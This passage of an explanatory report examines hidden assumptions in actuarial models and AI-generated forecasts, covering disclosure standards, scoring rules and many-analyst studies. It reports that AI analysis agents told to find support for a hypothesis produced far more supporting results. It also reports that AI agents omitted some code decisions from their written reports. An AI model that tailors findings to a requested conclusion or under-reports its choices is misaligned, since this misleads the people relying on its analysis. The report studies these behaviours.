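# Governing the hidden assumptions in AI-generated forecasts and risk models

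## Models, forecasts and the judgment in them

Insurers, pension funds, banks and governments base many of their decisions on estimates of what a group of policies will cost, how likely a borrower is to default or where a storm will come ashore. Specialists produce these estimates with quantitative models, and every model depends on judgments about which data matter, which patterns will continue and what can safely be left out. Most of these judgments are not visible in the final estimate. Over several decades, actuaries, banks and their regulators developed ways to make them visible, all designed for models that people make. AI systems now produce forecasts and risk estimates too, and it is unclear how far those practices apply to them.

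### What a model is and who relies on it

A quantitative model represents part of the world in simplified form and turns data and assumptions into an estimate. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, Modeling*, which has applied to actuaries' modeling work in the United States since October 2020, divides a model into three components. The first brings in the data and assumptions, the second processes them, and the third translates the output into information a business can use.

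A forecast is an estimate of something nobody has yet observed, made only from information available at the time. It can be a single figure, a range, or the probability that an event will happen. A risk estimate is a forecast of how likely a damaging event is or how large a loss could be. Examples include "a 2% chance that this river floods the town next year" and the size of loss that an insurer expects to exceed only once in 200 years. The insurer's figure can't be checked against actual losses within anyone's career.

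*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the hedge fund Bridgewater, distinguishes statistical forecasting, which builds a mathematical model from tables of data, from judgmental forecasting, which reasons from news, reports and past experience. In its example, a company wants to know whether a building will gain value next year, and it can fit a model to the prices of similar buildings. If a news article then reports that the foundation of a nearby building is shifting, anyone can tell that this is bad for the price, but the model has no variable for it. The distinction is useful, but it can obscure the judgment involved in statistical forecasting, such as deciding which buildings count as similar.

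Actuaries estimate what uncertain future events (deaths, accidents, illnesses, early retirements) will cost insurers and pension funds, and how much money these institutions need today to meet that cost. *The use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in UK actuarial work* (Davies, Kinshuck and Paterson, 2023) defines actuarial work as work that involves the exercise of judgment and has actuarial science at its center. That definition includes estimating future death rates but excludes building a customer-service chatbot.

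Actuaries have also long relied on models they did not build. The Actuarial Standards Board began work on a modeling standard in the late 1990s because insurers were setting premiums with earthquake and hurricane models that other specialists had developed, and the actuaries who used them needed rules for relying on work outside their expertise.

The people who depend on such estimates rarely make them. An insurer's reserve is the money it sets aside now for claims it will pay later. If the estimate is too low, the company may be unable to pay, and if it is too high, policyholders pay for money that sits idle. A pension plan's sponsor sets its yearly contribution using an actuary's projection of how long members will live and what the investments will earn. Banks hold capital, shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors are hurt, and large banks use models to estimate how much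 they need. Emergency managers order evacuations based on storm forecasts. Actuaries call the person or body meant to rely on an estimate the intended user, and that user would usually struggle to redo the work.

### A reserve worked by hand

Suppose an insurer has a block of life insurance policies that would pay out 100 million dollars in 20 years if every policyholder kept the policy until then. Some policyholders will stop paying premiums and let their policies lapse, which ends the cover, and the insurer will no longer owe them the benefit. For simplicity, this example ignores future premiums, expenses and any refund on lapse. The insurer has to decide how much to hold today.

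The actuary needs two rates. Suppose 4% of the policies still in force lapse each year, and money the insurer sets aside earns 5% a year.

The lapses come first. After one year 96% of the block remains. After two years 96% of that 96% remains, or 92.16%. After 20 years the share is

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.442

so the insurer expects to pay about 44.2 million dollars instead of 100 million.

The second step converts that future payment into today's money, which actuaries call discounting. One dollar invested at 5% grows to 1.05 dollars after a year and 1.1025 after two. After 20 years it has grown to

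1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.653

dollars. Each dollar due in 20 years therefore needs only 1 ÷ 2.653, or about 38 cents, today. Dividing the expected payment by the growth gives the reserve:

44.2 million ÷ 2.653 ≈ 16.7 million dollars.

The actuary has declared two assumptions here, the 4% and the 5%. Both appear as named inputs, and a reader who dislikes either can put in another number. (What happens to the reserve then is a matter for sensitivity testing, further on.)

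The formula makes two more judgments that don't appear as inputs. The first is that both rates stay constant for two decades, which is implied by raising 0.96 and 1.05 to the twentieth power. Real policyholders often lapse at one rate in the first years of a policy and at another after ten years, and interest rates change all the time. The second, which is harder to spot, is that the lapse rate and the interest rate are unrelated, since the formula puts them in separate factors. The two may well move together, because policyholders who see better returns elsewhere when interest rates rise have a reason to give up their policies.

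The Actuarial Standards Board says in its standard that a model should represent features that could materially affect its output, including policyholders' options to surrender a policy, and that assumptions should be reasonably consistent with one another. But the Board defines an assumption as a type of explicit input, so the 4% is an assumption, while the independence of lapses from interest rates is part of the model's structure. The actuary must assess that structure too, though a reader will not find it in a list of inputs.

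### Three kinds of AI system

AI enters this kind of work in at least three ways, and the judgments end up in a different place each time.

A learned predictor is a machine-learning model trained on data to output one kind of estimate, such as a claim cost or a storm track. Training adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the outputs fit past cases. Nobody writes down a lapse rate or an equivalent assumption, and the internal numbers have no individual meaning that a reader could dispute. Davies and colleagues surveyed and interviewed UK actuaries in 2023 and found that insurance pricing was the main use of machine learning.

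Hurricane forecasting is a more recent case, with higher stakes. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) records that the US National Hurricane Center first brought AI-based models into its real-time operations in the 2025 season, including one from Google DeepMind. In October 2026 Hurricane Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane of the year (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), struck the Florida Panhandle near Destin. Conventional models, which solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, had at first pointed toward southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the DeepMind model pointed to the western Panhandle from the start, though it did less well on the storm's strength. The center's staff blend several models and still write the official forecast themselves. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist,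 told Meszaros that with the AI models "we don't know why they might get a forecast right", and said the same about their mistakes.

A language-model forecaster is a general AI system that reads a question, often searches for evidence, and gives a probability or a quantity. In Bridgewater's system, several AI agents research the same question independently. Each searches news sources, choosing each new search based on what the last one found, and then gives a probability. A supervisor agent reads their reasoning, runs further searches to settle disagreements, and produces one combined probability. A statistical correction then moves that number away from 50%, because Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%. For example, a model may give 60% for an event that deserves 85%. The user gets a single percentage, which depends on the choice of news sources,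 which agent's reasoning the supervisor favored, and the strength of the correction.

People already stake money on AI forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting founders of AI forecasting start-ups at a prediction-market conference. One said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Both founders were describing their own products, and the second acknowledged that luck might have played a part, so their accounts are better evidence that the systems trade than of how well they do it. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on conventional forecasting questions.

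An AI-built model is a conventional quantitative model in which an AI agent chose the structure, code or inputs. Suppose an insurer asked an agent to estimate the reserve for the block of policies above. The agent might look up an industry lapse rate, settle on 4%, write the same formula and return the same 16.7 million. An expert could open the file and follow every line, which is impossible with the hurricane model. But the file would not show why the agent assumed that lapses don't depend on interest rates, or whether it considered the point.

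There is less evidence of this third kind in live use. In 2023 Davies and colleagues heard from a few organizations that were developing in-house language models to build entire financial models from plain-English requests. *SOA Member AI Survey* (Alaimo, 2025) covers members of the Society of Actuaries, a North American professional body, in the summer of 2025. Among those who spent any time using AI, 48.1% of actuaries with ten years' experience or less used it to generate code, compared with 28.7% of those with more experience. That category includes scripts for tidying spreadsheets as well as pricing models, and most respondents spent under five hours a week on AI of any sort. The survey therefore shows that AI-written code is entering actuarial work, but not how much of it ends up in models that people rely on.

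Investment may be further along. Bridgewater tells investors that AI tools generate the investment logic of its AIA Labs Macro Strategy, and Fortune (2024) reported on a $2 billion Bridgewater fund that uses machine learning to make decisions. "Investment logic" could mean an AI-built model, a learned predictor or a mixture. Mixtures are fairly common. A language-model forecaster can get one of its figures from a learned predictor, and an agent that builds a model can train a learned predictor as part of it.

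### Four practices for checking a model

Four practices recur wherever institutions rely on models, and the Actuarial Standards Board provides for all of them in some form.

Disclosure means telling the intended user what the estimate assumes and where it is weak, as when the actuary prints the 4% and the 5% next to the 16.7 million. Sensitivity testing means rerunning the model with changed assumptions to see how far the result moves. In peer review, a qualified person who did not produce the work examines it. The actuarial standard states only that an actuary "may consider" such a review. Validation is an organized assessment of whether a model is sound and performs as expected for its use, and can include comparing its output with actual outcomes or with another model's output.

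### Scoring a probability

An estimate of a quantity is easy to compare with what happened. If the insurer pays 50 million dollars in year 20, the forecast of 44.2 million was 5.8 million too low. A probability is harder to check, because an event given a 70% chance either happens or does not, and neither outcome proves the 70% wrong.

One answer is to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as predicted, so that those given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The National Hurricane Center checks the calibration of its outlooks, which give the probability that a patch of disturbed weather will develop into a tropical cyclone. Cangialosi and colleagues found the two-day Atlantic outlooks for 2025 generally well calibrated, but in the seven-day outlooks, storms formed somewhat more often than the lower probabilities implied.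 The hedging that Bridgewater's researchers correct for is also a failure of calibration.

The other common measure, the Brier score, gives a single number. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average the squares. Lower is better. Here are three forecasts:

| Stated probability | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
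|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | happened (1) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 70% | did not happen (0) | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 20% | did not happen (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.54, so the average across the three forecasts is 0.18. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. Most of the score comes from the middle row, but 70% may have been the right forecast, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Three forecasts are far too few to judge calibration.

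Squaring the gap has a purpose: it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q. The score to expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and the forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% raises that to 0.25. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

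Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that scoring rules such as the Brier score reward sharpness as well as calibration. In a town where it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.16, and one who can tell wet days from dry ones will get a lower, better score.

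Some public comparisons reverse the scale so that higher is better. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes one from ForecastBench, an AI forecasting benchmark, where an infallible forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. His figures fit subtracting the square root of the Brier score from 1 and multiplying the result by 100. On that scale, the three forecasts in the table would score about 58.

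## What makes an assumption hidden

The Actuarial Standards Board counts only explicit inputs as assumptions, so its rules for inputs cover the 4% lapse rate in the reserve example, while its guidance on model structure covers the independence of lapses from interest rates. The rules for inputs are more detailed. An actuary setting an assumption should consider actual experience, or comparable industry experience if that is too limited. The actuary should also disclose any material inconsistency between assumptions and, when reusing a model, check where practical that the old inputs still fit. The guidance on structure is mostly a list of points to consider, such as the level of detail. The sensitivity tests it describes vary "key assumptions used as input", so they can leave the structure untested.

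Which rules apply can depend on how someone wrote the model. Suppose the actuary adds a number for how much the lapse rate rises with each percentage-point increase in interest rates, and sets it to zero. The reserve is still 16.7 million dollars, but the zero is now an input, so the guidance on assumptions covers it. If a colleague later deletes the number to tidy the spreadsheet, the judgment remains in the model, but the guidance no longer covers it.

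The Financial Reporting Council's *TAS 100* (2023), the general standard for actuarial work in the UK, defines model risk as the risk that a model contains errors of implementation, or uses assumptions that nobody can rigorously justify or that don't hold in the case at hand. The US definition is based on consequences, namely harm from relying on a model that doesn't adequately represent its subject, or from misusing it. A missing link between lapses and interest rates is plainly a model risk in the US sense, but in the UK sense it is one only if leaving something out counts as an assumption, and the glossary doesn't define "assumption". However, under a separate principle in *TAS 100*, anyone exercising a material judgment, whether or not that judgment is an input, must consider credible alternative methods, models, data and assumptions, and how the judgment could affect outcomes.

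A hidden assumption is a judgment that affects the result but that nobody has stated where the user of the result would find it, whether or not it counts as an input. The same assumption can be hidden from one user and not from another. One stated in a comment on line 400 of the code is visible to the next programmer but hidden from the pension plan's trustees. If the actuary's report states that lapses don't depend on interest rates, that assumption is no longer hidden, even though a reader who disagrees would have to rebuild the model to change it.

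### Where judgment hides

Judgment can enter a model in at least six places, and some are much easier to inspect than others.

| Place | Example | Where a reader would have to look |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of data | Lapse rates taken from a decade of low interest rates | The data file and its dates |
| Form of the model | One lapse rate for all 20 years | The formula |
| What is left out | No link between lapses and interest rates | Nowhere: the reader has to think of it |
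| Training objective | Large misses count for more than small ones | The training code |
| Regularities learned from data | A relation between surrounding weather and a storm's track | Internal numbers that nobody can read directly |
| Defaults in code | Records with missing values dropped | The software's manual |

The training objective is the measure of error that a learned predictor is trained to minimize. It can determine what the prediction means, even though it looks like a technical detail. Suppose an insurer has ten similar policies, nine with claims of $1,000 and one with a claim of $91,000. The single prediction that minimizes average squared error is the mean, $10,000, while the one that minimizes average absolute error is the median, $1,000. If the insurer charged the median for each policy, it would collect $10,000 and pay out $100,000. Both objectives are standard, and the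 choice between them may appear only as one word in the training code.

Software defaults are judgments that a developer made for every user. By default, the standard regression function in R, a widely used statistical language, drops every record with a missing value. If older policies have patchier records and lapse less often, dropping incomplete records makes the estimated lapse rate too high, and the actuary may never have considered how to treat missing values. The Financial Reporting Council's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) makes actuaries responsible for open-source code they use in their work and lists the features a model omits among the common sources of model risk.

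*The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability*, a 2021 review covering several disciplines, groups analysts' choices under data preprocessing, parameters, models and methods. Someone makes each of these choices, even if only by accepting a default. A learned regularity, by contrast, follows from the data and objective that the people who trained the model chose, without anyone choosing the regularity itself.

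### Errors, biases and uncertainty

An actuary might defend a hidden assumption, such as treating lapses and interest rates as unrelated, but will correct an error as soon as someone points it out. For example, if the spreadsheet discounts the reserve over 19 years by mistake, the result is 17.5 million instead of 16.7 million.

A hidden assumption is also different from a bias, which the Financial Reporting Council defines as disproportionate weight for or against something. A hidden assumption need not favor either side. Bias can also be visible, as when actuaries add a margin for safety to their assumptions, which they often do and which the Council describes as intended bias.

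Even if every expert agreed on the model, ordinary uncertainty would remain, because nobody knows how many policyholders will let their policies lapse in year 12. A range can express this uncertainty, but the range also comes from a model, and it will usually be too narrow if it leaves out doubts about how the model was built.

### A test for the assumptions that matter

Any model contains many judgments, and most are harmless. To find the others, it helps to ask whether a competent analyst would have chosen differently and whether that choice would have changed the result enough to affect the user's decision. The UK principle on judgment covers both questions, since it requires actuaries to consider credible alternatives and effects on outcomes.

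The assumption that lapses are independent of interest rates easily passes the first half of the test, because policyholders have an obvious reason to leave when rates rise. For the second half, suppose that money will earn either 6% or 4% a year for the whole 20 years, and that either 6% or 2% of policies will lapse each year, with equal chances in each case. The averages are still 5% and 4%. If the two rates are unrelated, all four combinations are equally likely and the average reserve is about 18.4 million dollars. If high lapses always come with high interest rates, only two combinations remain and the average reserve is about 19.8 million. The link alone adds 1.4 million dollars, so an insurer that ignored it would hold too little in reserve.

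The weak point of the test is the word "competent". In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics check each of 40 analyses produced by AI agents for major flaws. At least two of the three reviewers found no major flaws in 31 of the analyses. But agreement between individual reviewers was weak, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who disagree about which analyses are sound may also disagree about which alternatives are credible. The second half of the test also misses judgments that are too small to matter individually but can matter together.

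It is harder to tell what counts as an assumption in an AI system. The weights of a neural network are the internal numbers that training adjusts, often millions of them. Nobody chooses their values, and changing one usually makes almost no difference to the output. If developers retrain the network from a different random start, nearly all the weights will differ, but the predictions may barely change. A single weight is therefore not an assumption in any useful sense, but a regularity that many weights produce together can be one, for example that storms in certain conditions turn north. A meteorologist could dispute that, but only if someone could first extract it from the network. The Financial Reporting Council allows for this situation in its guidance, noting that an actuary who has tried to explain a machine-learning model and still doesn't understand it may be unable to comply with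 the standard, and may want to reconsider whether the model is fit for use.

The base rate a language model uses, meaning how often a kind of event happens in general, is a different problem. Suppose the question is whether a company's chief executive will leave within a year. One analyst might start from 10%, the rate for large companies, and another from 25%, the rate for companies whose share price has just halved. Both starting points are reasonable and they lead to different forecasts, so the base rate passes both halves of the test. But when a language model makes the forecast, the base rate may never appear as a number. The user can ask for one, but the answer may not match whatever shaped the forecast.

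The easiest case is a default that an AI agent chose without reporting it, such as dropping incomplete records. It can pass both halves of the test, and anyone who reads the code can find it. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) estimated how common such choices are by using language models to match the decisions in the code of 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones, all of the same research question, to the written reports. Around 7 to 9% of the decisions were in the code but not in the reports. This estimate is uncertain, because using a different model for the matching roughly doubled it. The AI reports were no worse than the human ones. From the prose alone, the method recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% in the human analyses, though the human sample was small.

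### Many human teams, one dataset

The best evidence that such choices matter comes from experiments in which many analysts independently answer the same question with the same data. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams (61 analysts) a dataset on soccer players and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means skin tone makes no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for darker-skinned players. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

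The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs, nor their expertise, nor other analysts' ratings of their work readily explained the spread in results. A reader with only one team's paper could not have known that an equally careful team had reached a different conclusion.

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger version, in which 73 teams, with 161 researchers in total, used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of these researchers, 83% had taught data analysis and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method, yet their results ranged from large negative to large positive effects. The organizers recorded every step of each team's work because they expected this to explain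 much more of the variation than earlier studies had, but according to Balaji and colleagues, 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, not one. The data contained at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, in areas as different as health care and housing, and there is no reason to expect them all to give the same answer. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had deliberately reproduced a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's point weakens the study as evidence that experts disagree about a precisely stated question, but the judgments are just as hidden. Someone who reads that "immigration reduces support for social policy" can't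 see that the analyst used attitudes to housing to represent social policy in general.

These studies estimate effects in past data, and no later event will show which analysts were right. Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether their forecasts were right. An insurer estimating a 20-year reserve has to wait much longer, so its position is closer to that of the soccer analysts.

### Many AI agents, one dataset

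In 2026 several groups repeated these experiments with AI agents. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) removed the ambiguity Engzell had complained of by specifying in advance the exact quantity each agent had to estimate. They ran agents built on four language models 4,946 times on three datasets, including the soccer data. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and approved 67% of them. Results differed widely even among the approved runs. On a question about television news and political views, some found a positive effect and others a negative one.

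Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. In the most skeptical prompt, they described the hypothesis as probably false. In the most favorable, they told the agent to find the strongest possible evidence for it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the favorable prompt on one dataset and 66 points higher on another. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which the agent was told to find support, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

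They also found a case where the undocumented choices made little difference. They gave agents the method that one human soccer team had documented and left the remaining decisions open, and the agents' estimates clustered around the team's own.

Miao and colleagues found a stronger effect of prior belief. They gave agents the immigration data along with a short paragraph stating a view for or against immigration, and asked all of them to analyze the question rigorously. The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Some of the gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes. The result probably differs from Bertran's because each of these agents fitted 100 models, in ten rounds, before choosing only one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical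 in the first round and drifted apart as the agents decided what to try next.

Because the agents logged everything, Miao and colleagues could also see which choices affected the results. Of the 4,392 analyses that passed an AI review, 71% gave a negative estimate. The measure of immigration mattered most. With other choices held equal, using the number of immigrants living in a country cut the odds of a positive conclusion by about 90%, while using the number arriving multiplied them by about five. The range covering the middle 95% of estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average margin of error that a single analysis reported, so a conventional confidence interval left out most of the uncertainty on this question.

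*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six language models on one data-analysis task and found that output differed between runs even when the instructions and settings were identical.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports the experiment with the clearest causes. It gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and asked how six properties of the market had changed. On trading volume, the middle half of the answers spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and the choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares accounted for 95% of the variance. Agents that used dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while agents that used shares found a decline of about 4.6%. Both can be true because the fund's price rose over the decade, so fewer shares could change hands for more money. A user told only that "volume grew by 6% a year"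 would have a correct figure but might draw the wrong conclusion. The causes were harder to trace for one of the other properties, where the most important single choice explained only 14% of the variance.

The choices also depended on the model. Every agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 measured market efficiency with one type of statistic, while 87% of those running on its Sonnet 4.6 used another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with 35 agents running on OpenAI models, 34 of them measured volume by counting shares. The spread in the volume estimates shrank from 10.7 points to 1.7, even though the question was just as ambiguous.

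Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence that a choice was obvious. All 150 agents in the main experiment estimated change over time by fitting a trend line. In an earlier study of similar questions with human finance researchers, 58% of the teams calculated relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions, which asked for an average change per year, may have encouraged trend lines. The choice still passes the first half of the test, because most of the human teams chose differently. Someone comparing only the 150 agent reports would have found no disagreement about the method, and so no reason to question it.

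## What actuaries must disclose about their assumptions

The simplest remedy for a hidden assumption is for whoever made it to state it. Professional standards in the US and the UK require the actuary who issues an estimate to disclose the assumptions behind it to the intended user. If the report on a pension plan gives the assumed investment return, for example, the trustees can ask another expert whether it is too high. Disclosure also makes it clearer who is responsible for an assumption that turns out badly.

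### The rules in force in the United States

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41, Actuarial Communications* (2010) covers written, electronic and oral communications about actuarial work. If an intended user will rely on the findings, the actuary should complete a report that identifies the methods, procedures, assumptions and data. Even when the reader is a board of trustees, the report should be clear enough for another actuary in the same field to judge objectively whether the work is reasonable. It should also state its purpose, any cautions about uncertainty, any conflict of interest, and the date of the latest information the actuary considered.

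An actuary is responsible for every material assumption in the report unless the report attributes it to someone else. Suppose an insurer's management tells the actuary to use a 4% lapse rate. If that figure doesn't conflict significantly with what the actuary considers reasonable, the actuary doesn't have to disclose where it came from. If it does, the actuary should disclose the assumption, who chose it and why, and the conflict. The same applies if the actuary wasn't qualified to judge the figure or couldn't have done so without a lot of extra work.

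The actuary can omit some of these disclosures when circumstances limit the report, as in a merger with a tight deadline, but must be ready to justify the omission. The Board expanded this exception after commenters objected, in 19 of the 37 letters on a draft, that the draft seemed to require full disclosure almost everywhere.

In its modeling standard, the Actuarial Standards Board adds duties for reports that rest on a model. The actuary should disclose:

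- the model's intended purpose
- material inconsistencies among the assumptions, with any known reasons for them
- materially unreasonable output that comes from combining assumptions
- material limitations and known weaknesses
- the extent of reliance on models that other people developed
- the extent of reliance on experts

The duty about combined assumptions covers cases where each assumption is defensible on its own, but several are optimistic and their combined effect is not defensible. The duty to disclose weaknesses applies only to "known" ones, so the actuary in the reserve example would have to disclose the missing link between lapses and interest rates only after noticing it. However, the standard does expect actuaries to understand a model's important dependencies.

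A separate rule applies when someone else developed the model and the actuary has limited ability to get information about it or understand how it works. The actuary should then disclose the extent of their reliance on the model and make a reasonable attempt to gain a basic understanding of it, including its intended purpose, how it generally works, what its results are most sensitive to, and its main strengths and limitations. When deciding how far to rely on experts, the actuary may also consider whether other specialists have reviewed the model and where they disagree.

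The modeling standard does not require an actuary to disclose confidential information. If a company licenses a hurricane model to insurers but keeps its equations secret, the actuary can comply by stating how much the premiums depend on the model. The user learns that some assumptions are unavailable, but not what they are.

### The proposed revision

The Actuarial Standards Board has been consulting on a replacement for its 2010 communications standard since June 2022. It released a third draft for comment on March 2, 2026, and its *Comments on proposed ASOP No. 41 revision (Third exposure draft)* (2026) lists 21 letters in response. The American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision of ASOP* (2026) lists two notable changes from the second draft: a longer discussion of disclosures, and guidance on conflicts with standards for particular practice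 areas.

In June 2026 the Actuarial Standards Board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* still showed the revision as not adopted. The Board scheduled two later meetings that year, for September 21–23 and December 2–4. Its standards normally take effect four months after adoption, so the 2010 text would still apply in early December even if the Board adopted the revision in September.

The revision would make its biggest changes to the rules for assumptions that someone else chose. The right-hand column below is based on the second draft, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41, Actuarial Communications* (2024), and applies when the actuary disclaims responsibility for the assumption.

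| Actuary's view of the assumption | Disclosure under the 2010 standard | Disclosure under the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| No significant conflict with what is reasonable | None | The assumption, who chose it and why, how far the actuary reviewed it, and the actuary's view |
| Significant conflict | The assumption, who chose it and why, and the conflict | Also how far the actuary reviewed it, how it conflicts, why the actuary still used it, and whether users can rely on the results |
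| Unable to judge | The assumption, who chose it and why, and the inability to judge | Also how far the actuary reviewed it, why the actuary couldn't judge it, and whether users can rely on the results |

The 2024 draft also added models to the list of things a report should describe and gave the communications standard the same exemption for confidential information as the modeling standard.

The third draft must have kept at least part of this scheme, since a letter from the American Academy of Actuaries' Life Practice Council (2026) proposes new wording for two of the statements an actuary could choose from. The letter also raises a problem that the revision leaves open. When the law prescribes an assumption, the actuary must identify it but need not warn that it is unreasonable, so readers may not learn of the actuary's doubts. The council's example is the reserve for a benefit that waives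 a policyholder's premiums, which insurers must calculate from tables that nobody has revised for a long time.

Other letters disagree about whose needs should count. The third draft would let actuaries omit disclosures when they judge that the intended users will be adequately informed without them. Kent (2026), writing for the Academy's Casualty Practice Council, calls this "a slippery slope", because regulators, auditors and examiners may need the information even when they are not intended users. She would allow omissions in a meeting with executives who already know the background, but never in a report. The Academy's Health Practice Council wants to narrow the audience. It proposes defining an intended user as part of the "primary audience", so that actuaries would not have to make disclosures for others who happen to use their work, such as researchers (American Academy of Actuaries,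 2026). It would still count regulators as intended users of anything that supports a regulatory filing.

The draft would keep the presumption that actuaries are responsible for whatever they don't attribute to someone else. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Comments on Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* (2026) asks that actuaries be allowed to divide that responsibility. For example, in a valuation of retirees' medical benefits, a health actuary may be responsible for the assumed growth in medical costs and a retirement actuary for the rest.

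### The United Kingdom's wider duty

The US duties mostly concern assumptions, methods and known weaknesses, but the Financial Reporting Council extends its communication duties to judgments of any kind. Under *TAS 100*, a report should describe each material judgment and the process that led to it. It should also describe the alternative models, data or assumptions the actuary considered, or explain why there were none, and show how sensitive the results are to the judgments. The Council calls these "should" statements regulatory expectations. An actuary who departs from them materially must show how the work still meets the mandatory principles.

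For the reserve, a UK report would therefore explain why the formula doesn't link lapses to interest rates, what other formulas the actuary considered, and how much the choice matters. If a client insisted on a lapse rate that the actuary thought inappropriate, the report should also indicate any material effect on the result. The 2010 US standard requires the actuary to disclose only that there is a significant conflict, so a report can comply without showing how much the conflict changes the reserve.

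The Council also pays more attention to whether the user understands. Actuaries must tailor a report to the user's skills and technical knowledge and correct any misunderstanding they become aware of. Because a long list of assumptions can hide the important one, they must also leave out immaterial information that obscures what matters, unless regulation requires it.

### Whether disclosure works

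Disclosure can fail to improve an estimate because the author doesn't know its assumptions or misstates them, because readers can't judge them, or because no one corrects the bad ones.

People who make estimates often don't know everything their estimates assume. The modeling standard's rule for other people's models reflects this, and software defaults create the same problem in an actuary's own work. The unreported decisions that Balaji and colleagues found in human analysts' code also suggest this, although the analysts may have known about some of them and thought them too minor to mention.

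The best evidence on whether disclosed assumptions are truthful comes from company pension plans. *Earnings Manipulation, Pension Assumptions, and Managerial Investment Decisions* (Bergstresser, Desai and Rauh, 2006) examines US companies from 1991 to 2002. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company's reported earnings included the return it expected on its pension fund, and any gap between expected and actual returns entered earnings only gradually. Managers chose the expected return and published it in the notes to the accounts. With a $10 billion fund, raising the expected return from 9% to 9.25% added $25 million to the year's pre-tax earnings. That would be a 0.5% increase for a company earning $5 billion, but a 25% increase for one earning $100 million.

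The researchers used this difference as a test. If managers were reporting what they believed, the assumed return should not depend on how much it affected earnings. But companies assumed higher returns when their earnings were more sensitive to the assumption, when they were preparing to acquire other companies, when they were close to an important earnings threshold, and when their executives were exercising stock options. The researchers also estimated that raising the assumed return by a quarter of a percentage point led to a 5% increase in the fund's allocation to stocks, as if companies were changing their investments to justify the assumption.

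The study is observational, and some companies had good reasons to expect higher returns, such as riskier portfolios. It is harder to explain why those reasons would arise just before an acquisition. Managers chose the assumed return, but the actuarial standard would rarely have exposed them, since an actuary who would have picked 9% is unlikely to find that 9.25% conflicts "significantly" with what is reasonable. Disclosure did help the researchers, who could detect the pattern only because companies had published their rates. But they needed years of data on many companies, and the rate would have looked ordinary to someone reading one set of accounts.

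Even professional readers can fail to use what companies disclose. *The Perils of Pensions* (Picconi, 2006) found that neither share prices nor analysts' forecasts fully reflected what companies' pension disclosures implied for later earnings. The US standard uses another actuary, rather than a lay reader, as the judge of clarity, but actuaries can disagree. Kent asks the Board for practical guidance on this test because "reasonableness is in the eye of the beholder".

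### Lapse rates in long-term care insurance

A wrong assumption can go uncorrected even when it is on file with a regulator. Long-term care insurance pays for nursing homes and help at home. Americans typically buy it in middle age or early retirement, pay a level premium and claim, if at all, decades later. Someone who lets a policy lapse after ten years usually gets nothing back, and their premiums help cover the claims of those who stay. An insurer that expects more lapses can therefore charge less.

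Insurers that sold these policies in the 1980s and 1990s had little experience of their own and borrowed from other kinds of insurance. They commonly assumed that around 5% of policyholders would lapse each year once a policy had been in force for some time, while the actual rate turned out to be nearer 1%. The gap looks small, but it compounds. Leaving deaths aside, out of 1,000 policies

1,000 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 358

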